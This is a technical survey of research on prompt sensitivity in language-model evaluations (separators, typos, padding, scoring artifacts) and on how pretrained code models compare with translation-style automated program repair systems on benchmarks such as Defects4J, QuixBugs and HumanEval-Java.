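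Total scores can hide prompt sensitivity, as they can other kinds of brittleness. In this example, a model answers the same four questions with two different prompts, and each right answer scores 1.

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both prompts score 50%, so the spread is zero, although the model's success changed on half of the questions. To capture such changes, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variance of the results into two parts. With $Y$ for the result, $D$ for the question and $P$ for the prompt,

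$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\right)}_{\text{difficulty of the questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\right]}_{\text{choice of prompt}}.$$

In the example, the four averages have a variance of 0.125, and the last column has a mean of 0.125. The brittleness score is the prompt's share of the total, here 0.125 out of 0.25, or 50%.

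A high score on this measure can mean that the model does not know the answers. A model that guessed at random among four options would score close to 100% over many prompts, because no question would be consistently easier for it than another. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so they treat the prompt's share as an upper limit that includes random variation. This variation can matter, as in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), where repeated runs of the same task with the same prompt agreed on success in 81% to 97% of cases.

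Sadrieh's experiments confirm that total scores miss much of the effect of wording. On average, the gap between the best and worst wording was 54% smaller over a whole dataset than on individual questions, because different questions had different best wordings. Searching for one good prompt for a whole dataset can therefore solve only part of the problem.

### One character between examples

Many prompts contain a few solved examples before the question, with a separator between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator and left the examples and questions unchanged. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to mathematics, scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of the three models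 in first place by choosing the separator.

GPT-4o had an even larger spread, scoring 78.59% with "@" as the separator and 32.97% with "?", a difference of about 46 points. Its average over all separators was 69.30%, with a standard deviation of 8.80 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so most other separators gave much more similar scores. Few people would separate examples with a question mark, but the smaller open models also did badly with more natural choices such as "&" and "#".

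Llama-3.1-70B was no more consistent than the version with 8 billion parameters. On a test of common sense, its scores varied by 40 points depending on the separator between examples, compared with 29.1 points for the smaller model. Telling Qwen2.5-7B which separator the prompt used raised its MMLU score by 14.2 points, which suggests that some errors arose because the model could not tell where one example ended and the next began. When the prompt did not name the separator, a line break or an exclamation mark worked well.

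Su and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In a task where the model had to look up an entry among the examples, good separators increased its attention to the tokens it needed. This plausibly explains how the separator affects performance on this task, but not why one symbol works better than another.

### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

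Romanou and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They introduced typos, dropped common words, and split or merged words. They padded prompts with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. They added context, such as a role for the model or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table shows each model's score on the original questions, with no solved examples in the prompt, and how many points it lost under the most damaging change of each kind.

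| Model | Original score | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

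Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points with extra runs of spaces, 4.3 with typos and 1.9 with split words. Its sensitivity to such changes was similar to that of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. With only six benchmarks, the differences are too uncertain to show much about which model is steadier. Padding produced clearer differences. Opus 4.5 lost under 2 points, while the two smallest models in the table lost 16.5 and 21.6 points when the padding was quotation marks.

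Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. That is fair for word-level changes, but Opus 4.5 lost the least on average across the four kinds of change, at 2.6 points, compared with 3.6 for Qwen-32B and 11.5 for Llama3.1-8B. Brittleness scores also differed, with prompts accounting for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than about a quarter in the commercial ones. GPT-5's results are a poor guide to its usual performance because the researchers limited its reasoning.

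The word-level changes were severe. By default, each word had a 50% chance of a typo. A language model that checked 2,400 altered questions found only five missing information needed for the answer, and its judgements mostly matched those of human experts. But people may also make more mistakes on garbled questions, and Romanou and colleagues did not measure this. Adding five quotation marks at each end is a fairer test of brittleness, because it would hardly slow a human reader.

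Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. Llama3.1-8B did slightly better, perhaps because GPT-4o had put the questions into more standard language. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found paraphrases mostly harmless. It asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as a watercolour and a dog left out in the rain. Rewording 262 of these prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in how often the models chose the living subject. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, four ways of asking for several approaches all made coding agents reason more, but the increase ranged from 3.0 times for a concise request to 6.7 times for a wordy one.

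Small changes in score can reorder models that score similarly, though a few typos will usually not erase a lead of many points. A single alteration to the prompts changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. For the mildest alterations, the average rank correlation with the original order was about 0.9, close to what results when two neighbouring models swap places. Padding with line breaks reduced it to 0.63.

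### When the scoring is at fault

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) objected that part of the measured sensitivity comes from rigid answer matching. If a scoring program accepts an answer only in one exact form, it marks a right answer in another form as wrong. A new prompt may then lower the score by changing only how the model writes its answer.

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, gives the example of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The prompt asked for a diagnosis in a structured format with a field named "answer". When the prompt's vocabulary changed, the model still made the right diagnosis but named the field "My answer is", so a program looking for the original name would miss it. When the sentence structure changed, the model diagnosed fluid in the lungs instead. A more tolerant scoring program would have accepted the first response,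 but the second diagnosis would still have been wrong.

Some of the largest drops in Brittlebench look like the first kind of error. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama3.1-8B scored 21.9% without solved examples and 10.7% with them. The second score is well below the roughly 20% to 25% that guessing would give on questions with four or five options. The scoring program read only the option inside a specified tag, so many answers probably had a missing or faulty tag. Such errors matter to anyone whose software has to read the answer, but they do not show that the quotation marks reduced the model's ability to answer the questions.

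Scoring errors do not explain the whole loss in accuracy. In a separate experiment with Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which their program could not extract an answer. Typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. In the main results, the same three changes lowered it by an average of 5.1 points. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments may differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the changes having a small real effect that scoring errors enlarge.

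Sadrieh also found that rewording a prompt can change the answer itself. In a task with two possible answers, a small Llama model gave one of the two in every output that Sadrieh inspected, but which one it gave changed with the wording. Sadrieh adds that lenient scoring can hide this sensitivity to wording. One common method picks the most probable of a fixed set of answer options, without having the model write anything. It narrowed the gap between the best and worst wordings for all four models tested. A model may rank the right option highest under every wording and still write something else when answering freely.

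Evaluators score programming problems by running the code, which avoids the need to match answers. On HumanEval, a set of such problems, word-level changes reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the changes into their own code, for example writing `numbe r` instead of `number`, which made the program invalid. But HumanEval prompts contain code, where a space inside a name is an error rather than a harmless formatting change. Romanou and colleagues checked that their changes preserved the meaning of the multiple-choice questions, but that check does not apply to code.

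### A mathematical explanation

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain the effect by looking at what happens inside a model. Each layer of the network turns the prompt into a new hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the right next token $y$. A Taylor expansion estimates how much a function changes from its slope and the change in its input. With only the first term of the expansion,

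$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top (h_1 - h_0).$$

The right-hand side cannot be larger than the length of the slope vector times the distance between the hidden states. This gives an approximate upper bound:

$$\left|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\right| \lesssim \left\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\right\| \cdot \left\|h_1 - h_0\right\|.$$

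If the slope has a length of 0.02 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the bound is 0.02 × 70 = 1.4, so the probability of the right token could differ between the two prompts by a factor of about 4 (e^1.4). If the distance were close to zero, the two probabilities would have to be almost the same.

In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning rose from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. They infer that language models do not group equivalent prompts and have to learn each wording separately. Typos pushed hidden states further apart than changes in spacing and punctuation did, and paraphrases had the smallest effect. This fits the Brittlebench results for most models. Within a model family, a higher bound also went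 with a higher PromptSensiScore, an earlier measure of prompt sensitivity.

The explanation is incomplete. A high upper bound allows a large difference between two prompts but does not cause one. The approximation works best when the hidden states are close, and Liu and Chu apply it to hidden states that are far apart. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because for the classifier they scaled all hidden states to the same length, so no distance could exceed 2. They cannot have done this for the language model, where they report a distance of 70, so distances there can grow simply because the hidden states become longer.

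In another experiment, Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at one layer, and sensitivity fell. This is evidence that the distance between the states contributes to sensitivity, but making them equal would tend to bring the outputs together whatever had separated them. The measure also covers only the next token. If a new prompt makes the model begin with "The answer is B" instead of "B", the probability of "B" as the next token falls even though the answer is the same. The experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the pattern holds in much larger ones.

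### Training on many wordings

A developer can try to remove the sensitivity by fine-tuning a model on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, training them on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others with different kinds of tasks.

Training on different wordings of the same example can change a weight in opposite directions. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, at least two wordings gave updates in opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging the updates reduced the size of the change by about a fifth. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, ignores the smallest 20% of the updates. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the greater total and averages only the updates in that direction. If three wordings give updates of +0.6, +0.5 and −0.2, ordinary averaging gives +0.3, but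 Prompt-TIES gives +0.55.

On the two smallest models, Prompt-TIES and a variant roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same question. The smaller Qwen model also had its best average score with these methods, while the smaller Llama model lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh had fine-tuned those with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and suspects that Prompt-TIES does not work well with LoRA. Shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but did little to reduce the variation.

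Consistency can also mean giving the same wrong answer every time. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the smaller Llama model had been especially inconsistent. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but at least one of those answers was wrong. Sadrieh's main measure includes only questions that a model gets right under at least one wording. A model's figure can therefore improve if it starts to fail under every wording on a question that it used to get right under some, because that question is no longer counted. This cannot fully explain the smaller Qwen model's improvement, since its average score also rose.

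Another approach is to vary the type of question as well as its wording. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) trains models on the same questions in multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended formats. This could make a model less likely to tie its knowledge to one answer format, much as varied instructions made models less likely to ignore the rule in the card game.

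### Examples, reasoning and repeated sampling

Someone who cannot retrain a model can add solved examples to the prompt, ask for step-by-step reasoning or sample several answers. These can raise the average score, but whether they reduce brittleness depends on the cause of the errors.

Solved examples had mixed effects in Brittlebench. They raised Llama3.3-70B's score on the original questions from 66.4% to 67.7% and reduced the largest drop caused by padding from 6.7 to 4.2 points. But they lowered Qwen-32B's score on the original questions from 81.5% to 77.9% and increased the drop caused by typos from 7.5 to 18.3 points. Examples probably help most when they clarify an unclear task or answer format. They also introduce choices, such as their order and the separator between them. Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became much less sensitive to the order of examples when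 the prompt contained hundreds of them, far more than most benchmarks use.

Step-by-step reasoning raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 92.0% to 93.0% on the original questions and from 89.2% to 90.6% on the altered ones, so the loss from altering the questions shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The alterations also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as graded by another language model. This may explain why the reasoning did not help more.

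In other models, reasoning increased sensitivity to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a recorded sequence of actions carries out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to the instruction's wording but made those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model more sensitive. Larger models also tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones in the same family. Rigid matching of written answers is unlikely to explain these results because the models output scores.

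Repeated sampling has a different limitation. Taking the most common of several answers reduces random variation, but every sample still uses the same prompt. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, and each answer is independent. If each has a probability $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

The table compares two prompts, A and B, in two such cases.

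| Chance of a right answer with A and B | Gap with one sample | Chance of a right majority with A and B | Gap with five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | 99% and 84% | 15 points |
| 70% and 40% | 30 points | 84% and 32% | 52 points |

Voting raises the average over the two prompts in both cases, but it shrinks the gap between them only in the first, where the model is usually right with either prompt. In the second, voting makes the model more consistently wrong with prompt B, as it would with the hard versions of the Alice problem.

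Varying the wording between samples and then combining the answers can help more. Sadrieh describes an earlier method of this kind, Ask Me Anything, which turns each input into several questions and weighs the answers against each other. The final answer then depends less on any one prompt, but the model must still be right under enough of the wordings, and each additional wording requires another run.

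## Pretrained models against translation-style repair systems

Neural program repair systems have mainly used two formats to present a bug to a model. The older, translation-style systems rewrite buggy code as fixed code, and must learn to do this from past bugs and their fixes. Infilling systems delete the buggy code and have the model fill the gap, so they can use a model pretrained on ordinary code, without any examples of bugs.

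Most comparisons between pretrained models and translation-style repair systems date from 2022 and 2023 and use models that are small by current standards. They are outdated as a guide to choosing a tool, but they are still useful evidence on whether broad pretraining reduces overfitting.

A small bug from QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms with one bug each, illustrates both formats. The function should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

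```java
if (b == 0) return a;
else return gcd(a % b, b);
```

The last line should be `else return gcd(b, a % b);`. For 35 and 21, the correct version continues with (21, 14), (14, 7) and (7, 0), and returns 7. The buggy version keeps calling itself with (14, 21), because the remainder of 14 divided by 21 is 14.

### Learning from pairs of buggy and fixed code

To build a translation-style system, developers search the histories of open-source projects for changes that repaired a bug, often by looking for words such as "bug" or "fix" in the description. They pair the old code with the new. Xia and Zhang (2022), in *Less Training, More Repairing Please*, point out that these changes often include unrelated edits. Developers therefore tend to keep only short changes, which limits the kinds of repair that a model can learn. Zhong, Li and colleagues, in *Benchmarking and Categorizing the Performance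 of Neural Program Repair Systems for Java*, also found that nearly a third of the more than three million pairs in one system's training data were duplicates or contained no change.

The model reads the buggy code and writes the repair one token at a time. Training makes the developer's repair more probable. For a patch with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, that probability is

$$p(\text{patch} \mid \text{buggy code}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{buggy code}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

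A tool can't examine every possible patch. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ patches of five tokens. Beam search therefore keeps only the most probable partial patches at each step. With a beam of two, the tool might keep `gcd(a` and `gcd(b` and drop the rest. It runs the tests on the finished candidates, and researchers then check by hand whether the ones that pass are correct.

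Xia and Zhang describe how the best-known systems differ. SequenceR uses one LSTM to read the bug and another to write the fix. CoCoNuT processes the buggy line separately from the surrounding code. CURE trains first on a large body of code without bug labels, then on bug-fix pairs, and rejects patches with invalid names. Recoder writes edits to the program's syntax tree, which makes it harder to produce code that breaks the rules of the language. Because CURE already had some pretraining, the comparison with later models is partly between narrower and much broader pretraining. Some of the later models also never trained on bug-fix pairs.

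*An Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models of Code*, by Huang, Meng and colleagues, reports that a technique from earlier translation-style repair systems is unsuitable for pretrained models and sometimes harmful. To keep the vocabulary small, those systems replaced names in the code with generic labels, so that `gcd(a % b, b)` might become `METHOD_1(VAR_1 % VAR_2, VAR_2)`. This helps a model learn general editing patterns, but it also removes the name `gcd`, which may be the best clue to what the function should do.

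### Filling the gap

Xia and Zhang built AlphaRepair on CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters that had learned to restore hidden tokens in millions of functions. AlphaRepair hides the buggy code instead of random tokens and uses CodeBERT, without further training, to predict a replacement.

AlphaRepair first turns the buggy line into a comment, so that the model still has access to it, and puts blanks in its place. Some versions blank out the whole line, others keep its beginning or end, and others follow templates for common repairs, such as replacing an operator or changing a function's arguments. For the example bug, one version would be `else return gcd(___);`, with room for several tokens between the brackets. Since the length of the repair is unknown, AlphaRepair tries different numbers of blanks, from one up to ten more than the number of tokens in the original line.

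CodeBERT then fills the blanks from left to right, again with beam search. When it chooses the first token, the later ones are still blank, so its early probabilities are only provisional. AlphaRepair therefore scores each finished patch again. It hides one new token at a time, asks the model for that token's probability given everything else, and averages the logarithms:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid \text{all the other tokens}).$$

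This score resembles log-likelihood, except that the model also uses the code that follows each token. A high score means that the patch fits the surrounding code. The second scoring moved the correct patches from 612th to 418th place on average. Finally, AlphaRepair compiles the candidates and runs the tests.

AlphaRepair's results depend on templates designed by people as well as on pretraining. With only whole-line blanks, it fixed 20 bugs in the Defects4J 1.2 benchmark. Keeping parts of the original line added 28 fixes, using the templates added 21, and including the original line as a comment added 5, for a total of 74. Much of the improvement came from giving the model less code to write.

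### AlphaRepair on old and new bugs

Xia and Zhang compared AlphaRepair with Recoder and with TBar, a tool that applies hand-written repair templates and has no neural model. They used all 391 bugs in Defects4J 1.2 and 82 single-line bugs from the projects that version 2.0 added. Every tool received each bug's exact location. The wrong share is the proportion of plausible patches that are incorrect.

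| Tool | Correct / plausible, version 1.2 | Wrong share | Correct / plausible, version 2.0 | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaRepair | 74 / 109 | 32% | 36 / 50 | 28% |
| Recoder | 65 / 112 | 42% | 11 / 23 | 52% |
| TBar | 68 / 95 | 28% | 8 / 25 | 68% |

On the older bugs, the three tools fixed similar numbers, and TBar had the lowest share of wrong patches. On the newer bugs, AlphaRepair fixed more than three times as many as either of the others. TBar's share of wrong patches more than doubled, a much larger rise than one would expect by chance. Recoder's rise is weaker evidence because it had only 23 plausible patches on the newer bugs, and five fewer wrong ones would have put its share below a third.

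TBar overfits Defects4J 1.2 by Durieux and Martinez's definition, because it does significantly better there than on other bugs. Its templates may suit the older projects, or the newer bugs may need other kinds of repair. AlphaRepair fixed 44% of the selected bugs in the newer projects, which Xia and Zhang describe as harder, so those bugs were not hard for every method. The selection probably favoured AlphaRepair, which changes only one line at a time. The selection also makes it misleading to compare a tool's total on the full older set with its total on the newer one.

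In one of the newer bugs, the code checks whether a name is one of several HTML tags but leaves out "script". A repair tool is unlikely to have a template for inserting that word, and a translation model may never have trained on a similar repair. AlphaRepair inserted it, and its other candidates for the same place included "head", "html" and "font". Those candidates suggest that CodeBERT was using general knowledge of HTML, although it may also have trained on the repaired file.

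### Ten patches and a new benchmark

In *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten pretrained models, with 60 million to 6 billion parameters, and four older systems trained on bug-fix pairs. Each bug involved a single run of consecutive lines. They limited each system to ten patches per bug because an earlier survey had found that 93% of developers would review at most ten.

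To make a new benchmark, HumanEval-Java, they translated the Python programs in HumanEval and their tests into Java by hand and put a bug into each of the 164 programs. The bugs range from a wrong operator to a logical error over several lines. The table shows how many bugs the systems fixed correctly. The pretrained models had no fine-tuning and did not receive the buggy line.

| System | Defects4J 1.2 (130 bugs) | Defects4J 2.0 (108) | QuixBugs (40) | HumanEval-Java (164) | Total (442) |
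|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-6B, pretrained | 16 | 15 | 15 | 59 | 105 |
| PLBART-large, pretrained | 13 | 8 | 12 | 52 | 85 |
| CodeT5-large, pretrained | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| KNOD, trained on pairs | 20 | 13 | 10 | 18 | 61 |
| Recoder, trained on pairs | 24 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 52 |

InCoder-6B fixed 105 bugs, compared with 61 for KNOD, the best older system. But HumanEval-Java accounts for 41 of the 44 extra fixes. Across the two versions of Defects4J, InCoder-6B fixed 31 bugs, KNOD 33 and Recoder 35. With only ten patches per bug, broad pretraining alone gave no advantage on bugs from real projects.

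This pattern is hard to explain by the usual kind of contamination. Several of the pretrained models drew on data sources that contained Defects4J projects or the entire Defects4J repository. If the models had succeeded by recalling stored answers, we would expect them to do better on Defects4J than on the new benchmark, but they did worse.

HumanEval-Java is not completely free of contamination, because its programs are translations of Python solutions that had been public since 2021. The bugs are new, but a model that has learned the intended program can write the missing line without identifying the error. The programs are also short and perform familiar tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs larger programs that no model has trained on. Models released since 2023 may have trained on HumanEval-Java itself.

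CodeT5 was the exception among the pretrained models, and it shows that pretraining on code does not by itself make a model useful for repair. Its three versions fixed only 9, 9 and 11 bugs, far fewer than the older systems. Jiang and colleagues suspect that its pretraining differed too much from repair, since it included tasks such as labelling names and describing code in words. This can't be the whole explanation, because CodeT5 had also learned to fill gaps. Size does not explain it either. CodeT5-large has 770 million parameters, but PLBART-base fixed 72 bugs with only 140 million.

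### The buggy line

Three families of pretrained models fixed the greatest-common-divisor bug without access to the faulty line. The name `gcd` and the line `if (b == 0) return a;` were enough. The older systems started from the faulty line and made small changes to it:

| System | Last line of the patched function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | `else return gcd(a, b);` | Repeats the same call forever |
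| RewardRepair | `gcd(a % b, b);` | Does not compile |
| Recoder | `else return gcd(b % b, b);` | Repeats a call with 0 and `b` forever |
| KNOD | `else return gcd(a % b, a);` | Returns 0 for 35 and 21 |
| PLBART, CodeGen and InCoder | `else return gcd(b, a % b);` | Correct |

The example clearly shows how the methods differ, but it is weak evidence that pretrained models generalise better. The algorithm appears in many textbooks and projects, so the models could have memorised it.

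The older translation-style systems work better when the surrounding code gives few clues to the right answer. In the Defects4J bug Math-75, a function that should return a percentage returned a cumulative percentage. The fix is to call `getPct` instead of `getCumPct`. The older systems found it, but none of the ten pretrained models did. InCoder wrote new code that converted the input to a number and multiplied it by 100. This was a reasonable guess from the function's name, but it was wrong.

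When Jiang and colleagues added the faulty line to the prompt as a comment labelled "buggy line", all ten pretrained models fixed fewer bugs. InCoder-6B dropped from 105 fixes to 99, and PLBART-base from 72 to 36. In one case, InCoder repeated the faulty line. Ordinary code seldom labels a line as wrong, so the models may have learned little from pretraining about how to use such a label.

AlphaRepair gained five fixes from a similar comment, but it used a different model and added the comment after all its other techniques. It could also generate up to 5,000 patches for each bug, so a few bad ones mattered less than they would among ten patches. The two results show that the value of the same information depends on how the whole system uses it.

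Fine-tuning taught the models to use the faulty line. Jiang and colleagues trained each of the ten models for one pass over 129,300 bug-fix pairs, and all of them improved. InCoder-6B fixed 161 bugs, up from 105, and CodeT5-large fixed 125, up from 11. CodeT5 had evidently learned something useful in pretraining, but could not apply it to repair without examples of the task.

The fine-tuned models also acquired a weakness of the older systems. In one HumanEval-Java problem, the program should sort number words by value but sorts them as ordinary text. Before fine-tuning, and without being shown the faulty line, three families of models used a table of values from earlier in the function to sort the words correctly. After fine-tuning, they made small, wrong changes to the faulty line. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to favour small edits because most repairs in the training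 data are small.

Training on more pairs did not always help. On HumanEval-Java, CodeT5-large and CodeGen-6B did best after training on 10,000 pairs. InCoder-6B did best after 50,000, fixing 76 bugs compared with 70 after training on all the pairs. PLBART-large fixed 52 HumanEval-Java bugs before fine-tuning and 48 afterwards, although its total over the four benchmarks rose from 85 to 111. These are modest differences from single training runs, so they do not establish an ideal amount of data, but they are consistent with the experiments in which models trained on narrow data got better at familiar cases and worse when the task changed.

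### Whole functions and gaps

In *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, Xia, Wei and Zhang (2022) tested nine models without fine-tuning and sampled 200 patches for each bug. The strongest model was Codex, an OpenAI model for code with about 12 billion parameters. They also compared several prompt formats on the same model.

For whole-function repair, the prompt contained two solved examples, one from the same project as the bug, followed by the buggy function. Codex had to find the error and rewrite the function. For infilling, the prompt contained the code before and after the error, and Codex wrote only the missing part. In a third format, Codex wrote a single line.

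| Format and bugs | Correct / plausible | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole function, 255 bugs | 63 / 102 | 38% |
| Infilling, 154 bugs | 62 / 77 | 19% |
| Single line, only the code before the gap, 80 bugs | 32 / 37 | 14% |
| Single line, the code before and after the gap, 80 bugs | 39 / 47 | 17% |

These are all bugs from Defects4J 1.2. Codex fixed about as many by infilling as by rewriting whole functions, with half the share of wrong patches. But the infilling prompt showed where the bug was, and the infilling set included only bugs that a change in one place could repair, while the whole-function set also included bugs that needed changes in several places. The difference in the share of wrong patches therefore cannot be attributed to the format alone. On Defects4J 2.0 the shares were 47% and 34%, and the comparison has the same problem.

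The single-line results are a better comparison because the bugs and their known locations stayed the same. Adding the code after the gap raised the number of correct fixes from 32 to 39. It also slightly raised the share of wrong patches, but the difference is only a few patches. The extra code makes it easier to write a line that fits, for example by showing which variables the function uses next.

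Codex fixed 99 of the 255 bugs in at least one of three formats: rewriting the whole function, infilling, and generating a single line from only the preceding code. It fixed 63 by rewriting the whole function, and the other 36 only when the prompt revealed the bug's location. Testing a model with one prompt format can greatly understate what it can repair.

Xia and colleagues also found that correct patches tended to have lower negative log-likelihood than patches that failed the tests. Codex's single-line patches averaged 0.19 when correct, 0.28 when plausible and 0.57 when they failed. Testing the candidates with the lowest values first therefore found correct patches sooner. However, a user cannot tell from a low value whether the model worked out the repair or remembered it. The measure also separates correct patches from other plausible ones less reliably, because their values are often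 close.

### What else differed between the systems

The number of patches a system may try has a large effect on how many bugs it fixes. In Xia and Zhang's comparison, CURE correctly fixed 57 bugs on Defects4J 1.2 and Recoder fixed 65. Jiang and colleagues allowed ten patches per bug and counted 6 correct fixes for CURE and 24 for Recoder. They used fewer bugs, but the patch limit is probably the main reason for the drop, since systems such as CURE may need thousands of candidates. AlphaRepair's correct patches ranked 418th on average, so it would also have lost many fixes under a limit of ten.

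Xia and colleagues tested the effect of the patch limit by having InCoder-6B generate more patches per bug. On Defects4J 1.2, it fixed 37 bugs with 200 patches each and 64 with 2,000. Adding repair templates raised the total to 78, just above AlphaRepair's 74. A pretrained model may therefore look weaker than an older tool only because it generated fewer patches.

Size matters too, but it does not explain the advantage of pretrained models. In whole-function repair, GPT-Neo and larger related models improved steadily with size, from 6 fixes with 125 million parameters to 18 with 20 billion, but Codex fixed 63 with only 12 billion. Xia and colleagues attribute Codex's result to its training on code, which made up less than a tenth of the other models' data.

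The fine-tuned models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment offer a better comparison. Their training pairs came from a dataset that Recoder's developers had shared. CodeT5-small, with only 60 million parameters, fixed 89 bugs, while Recoder fixed 52. Model size is unlikely to explain the gap, but the systems differed in design as well as pretraining. Recoder still did better on Defects4J 1.2, with 24 fixes to 19. CodeT5-small's lead came from the other three benchmarks, as one would expect if Recoder, the older system, particularly suited the established benchmark.

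All these comparisons with older systems assumed that someone had already found the faulty code. Researchers often do this to compare patch writing alone, but it makes repair much easier. Xia and Zhang also tested AlphaRepair with an automatic method that ranks suspicious lines. AlphaRepair then fixed 50 bugs in Defects4J 1.2, compared with 49 for Recoder and 42 for TBar, and the shares of wrong patches were 44%, 49% and 48%. Its lead over Recoder on these older bugs nearly disappeared in this more realistic test, although it also had a narrower beam because it had to try up to 40 lines per bug. Xia and Zhang did not report the same test for the newer bugs, where its lead had been largest.

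### Contamination on both sides

CodeBERT's training data contained the repaired functions for 65 of the 391 older bugs. AlphaRepair fixed 10 of these (15%) and 64 of the other 326 (20%), so having the answer in the training data did not visibly help. Among the newer bugs, it fixed 5 of the 9 whose repaired functions were in the data and 31 of the other 73, but 9 is too few to draw a conclusion from. When the researchers rewrote the surrounding code by hand for the 15 bugs that AlphaRepair had fixed and whose answers were in the data, it still fixed all of them.

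Without the 15, AlphaRepair led the best older tool by 64 fixes to 63 on version 1.2 and by 31 to 10 on version 2.0. The lead on version 1.2 is not meaningful, but known contamination explains very little of the lead on version 2.0. However, a search for matching functions can miss near copies, and Xia and Zhang did not run the stronger test of retraining CodeBERT without the leaked functions.

Older systems also have a contamination problem. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier investigation which found that six of eight datasets for training such systems overlapped with Defects4J. These systems train on the bug together with its repair. Jiang and colleagues argue that leaks are less of a concern for pretrained models because their data often contains only one of the two versions. That argument is weaker for infilling, because CodeBERT was pretrained to fill in hidden code and can learn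 a repaired line from the fixed function alone.

Xia and colleagues also checked whether the models with public training data had copied their fixes from it. Of 128 fixes by these models, 48 matched the developer's code and had no correct alternative. They found 20 of those 48 in the training data, so exact copies can account for at most about a sixth of all the fixes. They could not run this check on Codex, their best model, because OpenAI had not released its training data.

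The comparison is also weakened because many figures for the older systems come from earlier papers. Xia and Zhang ran Recoder and TBar themselves on the newer bugs but used published counts for Defects4J 1.2. The original researchers had different computers, time limits and training data, and may have known better how to set up their own tools. A tool may therefore do worse on the newer bugs partly because different people ran it. Zhong and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires retraining the systems on the same data, because otherwise a better score could come from either the design or the data.

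### When the labels are uncertain

The wrong shares also depend on the judgement of the people who read the plausible patches, and reading them takes a lot of work. Zhong and colleagues checked 9,070 plausible patches from retrained systems and accepted 1,849, or about 20%. Their figure is not comparable with the wrong shares in the tables because it counts several patches for the same bug. It does show that passing a test suite can be a poor sign that a patch is correct when a system may propose many patches.

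In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) asks whether mistakes or gaps in these labels could change which tool wins a comparison. The method tries every possible value of the unknown labels and records the smallest and largest difference between two tools. The comparison is decided if the same tool wins throughout that range, and open otherwise.

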